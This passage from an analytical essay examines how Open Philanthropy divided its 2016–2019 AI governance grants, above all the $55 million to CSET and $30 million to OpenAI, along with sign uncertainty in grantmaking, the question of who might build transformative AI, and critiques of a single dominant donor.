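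The reply is a good answer to the charge that CSET started the rivalry but a weaker defence of the grant on its own terms. If trusted insiders made officials more careful, there should be signs of it that can be traced to CSET's advice, such as stricter testing of military AI or new talks with China. CSET may have encouraged such things in private briefings. Its best-documented effect, though, is a policy designed to widen America's lead, which the people who made it defend mainly in terms of military power and competition. Open Philanthropy had bet that good advice would moderate the pursuit of superiority, but the evidence so far suggests that the advice made that pursuit more competent.

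### CSET in 2025 and 2026

Toner replaced Murdick, who had led the center for nearly five years, as interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She was still interim when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*, but by August Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* listed her as executive director. A former Open Philanthropy analyst now runs the think tank that Open Philanthropy founded. Her having worked there since the beginning is enough to explain her promotion, but the promotion does little to quiet critics who see the two organisations as one network.

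CSET was planned as a group of 30 when Toner discussed it in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). She now leads about 50 people in analysis, data, operations and external affairs, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*. The center still recruits people with backgrounds similar to its founders'. Its new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe, came from the Department of the Navy, where she had led strategic assessment (HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*).

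Its other known funding is small by comparison. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology* lists a 12-month grant of $275,000 in October 2024, about 2% of what Open Philanthropy's August 2021 grant provided in an average year. If that three-year grant began when Open Philanthropy recommended it, it ended in the summer of 2024, so a center of 50 people must have had substantial money from somewhere since then.

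Reporters and legislators still consult CSET. In 2026 the Associated Press quoted Toner on the Pentagon's agreements to use commercial AI in classified systems, and the South China Morning Post quoted her on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American models. The center also has far more competition than it did in 2019, including from its own former staff. Khan has left government and is starting another think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft. Its first major report argues for stopping exports of an older class of chipmaking machine to China, and projects that if this happened, the United States could be making roughly 100 times as many AI chips as China by the mid-2030s.

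## How the money was divided, and which beliefs the division fits

CSET's founding grant was the largest of 19 grants from 2016 to 2019 that Open Philanthropy later counted, at least in part, as funding for AI governance. Muehlhauser listed them in a footnote to his December 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, along with one grant from 2015 and 17 from 2020. He sorted the grants by his estimate of the share of the money that supported governance: more than 90%, 35% to 90%, or less than 35%. He chose those cut-offs for convenience, and his estimates had no official role in budgeting. The estimates are rough, but they can be used to put limits on the total.

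### Adding up the grants

The limits come from multiplying each grant by the lowest and highest share its band allows. The shares are 0% to 35% in the bottom band, 35% to 90% in the middle band, and 90% to 100% in the top band. OpenAI is in the middle band, so its $30 million counts as at least $10.5 million (30 × 0.35) and at most $27 million (30 × 0.9).

| Recipient | Year of award | Amount ($ million) | Governance share | Counts as ($ million) |
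|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University, for CSET | 2019 | 55.00 | over 90% | 49.50–55.00 |
| UCLA School of Law | 2017 | 1.54 | over 90% | 1.38–1.54 |
| Yale and Oxford, for Dafoe | 2017, 2018 | 0.73 | over 90% | 0.66–0.73 |
| Center for a New American Security, for Danzig | 2017, 2018 | 0.66 | over 90% | 0.59–0.66 |
| Wilson Center | 2018 | 0.40 | over 90% | 0.36–0.40 |
| George Mason University, for Hanson | 2016 | 0.28 | over 90% | 0.25–0.28 |
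| OpenAI | 2017 | 30.00 | 35–90% | 10.50–27.00 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | 2016 | 0.20 | 35–90% | 0.07–0.18 |
| AI Impacts | 2016, 2018 | 0.13 | 35–90% | 0.05–0.12 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2017, 2018 | 14.25 | under 35% | 0–4.99 |
| 80,000 Hours | 2018, 2019 | 5.31 | under 35% | 0–1.86 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2016, 2017, 2018 | 0.45 | under 35% | 0–0.16 |
| **Total** | | **108.9** | | **63.4–92.9** |

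Governance therefore received between $63 million and $93 million of the $109 million. More than half of that $30 million range comes from uncertainty about OpenAI.

Muehlhauser's list is slightly incomplete. It leaves out a $100,000 grant from 2019 that appears in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute*, and a 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy said it was renewing in 2018. The Future of Humanity Institute's package could have a larger effect. The table uses the $12.25 million that Open Philanthropy had committed, but the package could have reached £13.4 million, or almost $18 million at the exchange rate of Dafoe's Oxford gift. Counting all of it would raise the top of the range by about $2 million.

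CSET received 57% to 80% of the governance money, depending on how much of the other grants went to governance. CSET and OpenAI together received 85% to 96%. The other 17 grants, which paid for nearly all the independent research and training, totaled between $3.4 million and $10.9 million.

These shares count each grant in full on the day Open Philanthropy awarded it. But CSET's money was to last five years, so only about $11 million of it was for 2019. Counting only the first year of CSET's grant lowers the governance total for the period to between $24 million and $49 million, and CSET's share to between 21% and 44%. OpenAI's three yearly payments of $10 million began in 2017. If all three had arrived by the end of 2019, OpenAI might have received more governance money in the period than CSET did. Some of the smaller grants also ran past 2019, so spreading those over their terms would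 lower the total further.

The listed grants totaled $0.6 million in 2016, $34.2 million in 2017, $14.3 million in 2018 and $59.8 million in 2019. Muehlhauser said that annual spending depended on available staff time and especially on which opportunities turned up, so a jump in the total need not reflect a change of mind. Even in the year of the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy said its annual giving on AI risks was smaller than its giving in global health or scientific research.

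### Was governance the smaller part of the AI program?

Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that donors and researchers in this field focused mostly on technical safety until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, then moved much of their attention to policy. Open Philanthropy's early spending fits that description only if the two largest grants are left out.

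Technical spending is harder to add up because Muehlhauser made no similar list for it. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $11 million on AI in 2016. At most $0.6 million of that went to grants on the governance list, and much of the rest went to technical safety research. In 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017*. The first class of doctoral fellows and the 2018 scholarships for safety researchers add about $1.4 million. Together with the rest of the 2016 spending, these grants come to roughly $15 million, mainly for technical work. That total excludes any other technical grants from 2017 to 2019 and the part of the grant to OpenAI that supported alignment research.

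So governance probably received more than technical safety in total, though the missing grants make the size of the gap uncertain. Without the grants to CSET and OpenAI, technical safety received more. The 2017 grant to MIRI alone was slightly larger than the seven other grants in the top governance band combined ($3.75 million against $3.6 million), even though Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda when it first funded the group in 2016. To an organisation seeking ordinary project money, Open Philanthropy would have appeared to favour technical work, as Karnofsky's 2016 posts suggested it would.

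### What a chance of harm does to a grant

Muehlhauser explained the choice of governance grants mainly by sign uncertainty. For example, speeding up AI development might make everyone richer and so make politics less zero-sum, but it might also leave too little time to develop and test the safeguards that transformative AI would need. A donor who can't tell which effect is larger doesn't know whether to try to speed up AI development or slow it down.

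In his example of a $1 million grant, a 20% chance of harm halved the average result, so each unit of benefit cost $50,000 instead of $25,000. The table below adds two cases with higher chances of harm.

| Chance of +100 units | Chance of −100 units | Average result | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
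| 40% | 40% | 0 units | no amount is enough |

The cost per unit of net benefit rises faster as the chance of harm approaches the chance of benefit, so a grant that looks likely to do good can still be a poor use of money. Open Philanthropy traditionally compared grants with a minimum benefit per dollar, which it called its "100x bar", but in 2020 it was still deciding what standard to use for grants meant to improve the long-term future. Muehlhauser wrote that he had encountered sign uncertainty (uncertainty about whether a grant would do more good than harm) more often in governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, including technical alignment research.

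Extending his example shows that research can be very valuable in this situation. Suppose a $200,000 study could reliably reveal whether the $1 million grant would do harm. The funder would then cancel the grant in the harmful 20% of cases. Its average spending would be $200,000 + 0.8 × $1 million = $1 million, and its average result would be 40 units. The cost per unit would return to $25,000, from $50,000 without the study. If the study caught only half of the harmful cases, the cost per unit would be about $37,000. A study that never detected harm would add $200,000 to the cost without improving the result.

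Backing a particular law in 2016 would have meant making the main grant without the study. Funding training and advice let Open Philanthropy decide later which laws to support, whereas a group that has campaigned for a law for years will find it hard to reverse its position. Open Philanthropy did not rule out advocacy, but Muehlhauser said in 2020 that it had no concrete list of goals to support because its expectations were still changing. His two examples of work on chosen goals were both from 2020 and concerned assurance, meaning ways to gain justified confidence that an AI system will behave as intended.

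The reasoning explains the lack of campaigns better than it explains how the money was divided. Sorted roughly by main purpose, about $56 million went to advice for policymakers (CSET, the Wilson Center and Danzig's outreach) and only about $2.9 million to projects that were mainly research, such as Dafoe's and Hanson's. The research total is still less than $8 million if it includes the largest possible governance share of the Future of Humanity Institute's grants. If nobody yet knew which goals were good, one would expect a larger share to go to the people trying to find out. A shortage of suitable researchers may explain part of the difference. CSET also did research, though mostly on existing technology.

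Muehlhauser's model of success was a case of experts advising lawmakers. As the Soviet Union broke up, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on preventing their spread. Its members included Ash Carter, who co-wrote its report on Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter's group to brief two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The law the senators introduced later that year provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the program had deactivated over 7,616 warheads.

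The case shows how much a foundation can achieve when its experts have a plan ready at the right moment. But nearly everyone in Washington agreed that loose nuclear weapons were bad, so there was little uncertainty about whether acting would do good or harm. Muehlhauser also mentions in his notes that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter met them, so the report may have mattered less than his opening story implies. Muehlhauser said he was using the law only as an example of large impact, not comparing AI to loose warheads.

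Muehlhauser's examples of helpful AI work were much more modest. The copy on the website of Open Philanthropy's successor lists several, including Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, the Wilson Center seminars, 80,000 Hours' career guides, several OpenAI reports and Saif Khan's analysis of semiconductor supply chains. He suspected that each had improved the odds of a good outcome, though presumably by very little, and he was usually still somewhat unsure whether the work had helped or harmed. Many of these works came from groups that Open Philanthropy funded, so the list is a funder's impression of its own grantees as much as of the field.

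### Four possible builders

A grant is evidence that its funder held a belief only if the funder would have been less likely to make the grant without that belief. One way to test this is to take four possible answers to who builds transformative AI and rate how useful each grant would be under each answer. The ratings below are judgements.

| Grant | A few visible firms | A hidden small team | Universities | A state project |
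|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, if OpenAI is one of them | Low | Some, through published safety work | Low, unless the state relies on OpenAI |
| CSET and the Wilson Center | High | Low | Some | High if American, less if foreign |
| Danzig's outreach | Some, if armed forces buy from the firms | Low | Low | High |
| Dafoe's research | High | Low | Some | High |
| UCLA's legal research | High | Low | Some | Low |
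| Hanson's scenarios | High, if no firm dominates | Very low | High | Very low |
| Career advice and training | Some | Some | Some | Some |

The OpenAI grant depends more than any other on a belief about where the important decisions will happen. Its main benefit was a role in one laboratory, which is worth little if those decisions happen elsewhere. Open Philanthropy stated this belief when it announced the grant in *OpenAI general support* (2017), but there it also described much of its other work on AI as an effort to build a field that could respond to many possible futures. OpenAI accounts for between 14% and 34% of the governance money, so at most about a third of that money clearly rested on a belief about which kind of organisation would matter.

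The grant to CSET rested on a different belief, that the United States government's decisions would matter. This could be true if private companies build the technology, because the government can regulate them, buy from them or control their exports. It is more obviously true if the government builds the technology itself. If China's government builds it, CSET's translations and its analysis of Chinese purchasing would help American officials understand what they face, although the center could hardly advise the builders. The $55 million is therefore poor evidence of whether Open Philanthropy expected firms or states to build the technology, since someone who expected either could have made the same grant for the same reasons.

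Universities raise a smaller problem for CSET. An American university is easy to find and usually depends on public research money, so the US government has ways to influence it, and advice about visas and research funding would be useful. But if many universities in many countries were close to transformative AI, no single government could set the rules, and Dafoe's work on international agreements might become more valuable than any work aimed only at the US government.

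A hidden team is the worst case for the portfolio. The two grants that made up 85% to 96% of the governance money would both lose most of their value, because neither OpenAI's board nor the government would know whom to influence. CSET's tracking of chips and talent might help identify the team, and career advice would help if a member of the team had taken it.

Open Philanthropy's staff probably thought a hidden team was unlikely, but the grants are weak evidence for this. Even a donor who feared hidden teams could have done little about them beyond paying for training and published safety methods, both of which Open Philanthropy funded.

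Hanson's grant depends more on an assumption about who is in control than the other research grants do. Open Philanthropy paid him to study multipolar scenarios, and that research would lose most of its value if a secret team or one government took a decisive lead. But $277,435 is small enough to spend on a scenario that the funder thinks improbable.

The grants to the Future of Humanity Institute are mixed evidence about who Open Philanthropy's staff expected to build AI. The institute's biosecurity work doesn't depend on who builds AI. But in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), staff gave the institute's technical collaboration with DeepMind as one reason for the grant, because they considered DeepMind a leading developer. They also planned to ask later how the institute's work with industrial laboratories was going. Together with the OpenAI grant, this is good evidence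 that in March 2017 staff wanted connections to companies they expected to matter, but it doesn't show that they expected companies to stay in charge through the whole transition.

Muehlhauser offered a scenario in which a small number of AI systems with narrow abilities might run key parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and cause an unintended war. He hoped this was very unlikely, and noted that it might not be typical of the risks Open Philanthropy would focus on. In such a case, the people to reach are the armed forces that decide to use the systems, whoever wrote the software. Danzig's outreach and CSET's advice suit this danger well, unlike the seat on OpenAI's board.

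### One donor's network

A portfolio can be sensible for one foundation and still give that foundation too much power over a young field. Campos and Schiff describe Open Philanthropy as the field's main grantmaker, having granted $330 million by 2023 for technical and governance work combined. They argue that this steady funding let it express "its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". They also cite other critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture".

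Some of Open Philanthropy's own explanations support the charge. Beckstead listed the Future of Humanity Institute's agreement with effective altruism among its strengths. He also helped investigate the 2018 grant to 80,000 Hours. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* lists the much larger grant that followed, $4.8 million over two years, under Open Philanthropy's work to grow the effective altruism community. The same people also appear in several grants, most clearly Toner, who had ties to Danzig's, Dafoe's and CSET's grants.

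The sums could also be very large relative to the recipients' budgets. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called the institute's package the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with £6 million promised up front. At full value, it would have provided more than £4 million a year to an institute that had been spending about £1 million a year. CSET had another significant donor within its first year, as Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million over two years from November 2019 for a program on AI and cybersecurity. That is $1 million a year, compared with $11 million a year from Open Philanthropy. The Hewlett money paid for an introduction to accident risk in cyber operations, so Open Philanthropy wasn't the only donor at CSET interested in accidents.

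Dependence on one donor makes sign uncertainty worse. If ten donors with different views misjudge a goal, some of their mistakes may cancel out, but a single donor who also funds the researchers, the advisers and the people training to replace them can spread the same mistake through the whole field. Grantees who notice the mistake have a financial reason to keep quiet. Campos and Schiff mention a more practical danger, that a field with a few rich donors suffers when one of them fails, as happened after Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses collapsed in 2022.

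They also argue that close ties between funders and AI companies, including friendships, may make it harder to support work that the companies' leaders would find hostile. They contrast the field with Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner who threatened the reputations of companies such as Revlon and McDonald's while also negotiating with their staff. None of the 19 grants had the stated purpose of putting pressure on AI companies. General support for the Future of Life Institute, which Good Ventures described as a research and outreach group, probably came closest to funding a public campaign. This pattern fits Karnofsky's fear of premature regulation and a wish to protect friends equally well.

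Open Philanthropy does not appear to have answered Campos and Schiff directly, but its earlier statements partly answer them. It was reluctant to provide too much of any group's budget. When it funded 80,000 Hours in 2017, it planned to limit the next grant to the smallest of three sums, one of which was the amount the group raised from other donors that year. Such a rule rewards a grantee for finding other support. Muehlhauser also said that Open Philanthropy would fund useful work even if the grantee had no interest in transformative AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, UCLA and the Wilson Center all had their own reputations and purposes before Open Philanthropy funded them.

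The best defence of Open Philanthropy's dominance is that few other donors wanted to fund the field. A donor who enters a neglected field will dominate it for a while. Refusing to fund Dafoe or CSET would have made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy mainly by making it smaller. Musk's support offset that dependence less than it seemed to. According to later accounts, he contributed only $38 million to OpenAI himself, though Campos and Schiff treat the $1 billion pledged to it as money that he and others had donated.

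This defence justifies the amount of money better than the choice of people, because a lack of other donors doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy so often valued agreement with its own aims in the people it funded. It could have set aside part of the budget for critics, or let outsiders with different views choose some of the grants. Campos and Schiff don't show that broader funding would have led to better research, and they say that interviews and historical work are still needed to understand the field. Their criticism is strongest as a warning that the recipients were likely to make the same mistakes and that none of them was well placed to correct them.
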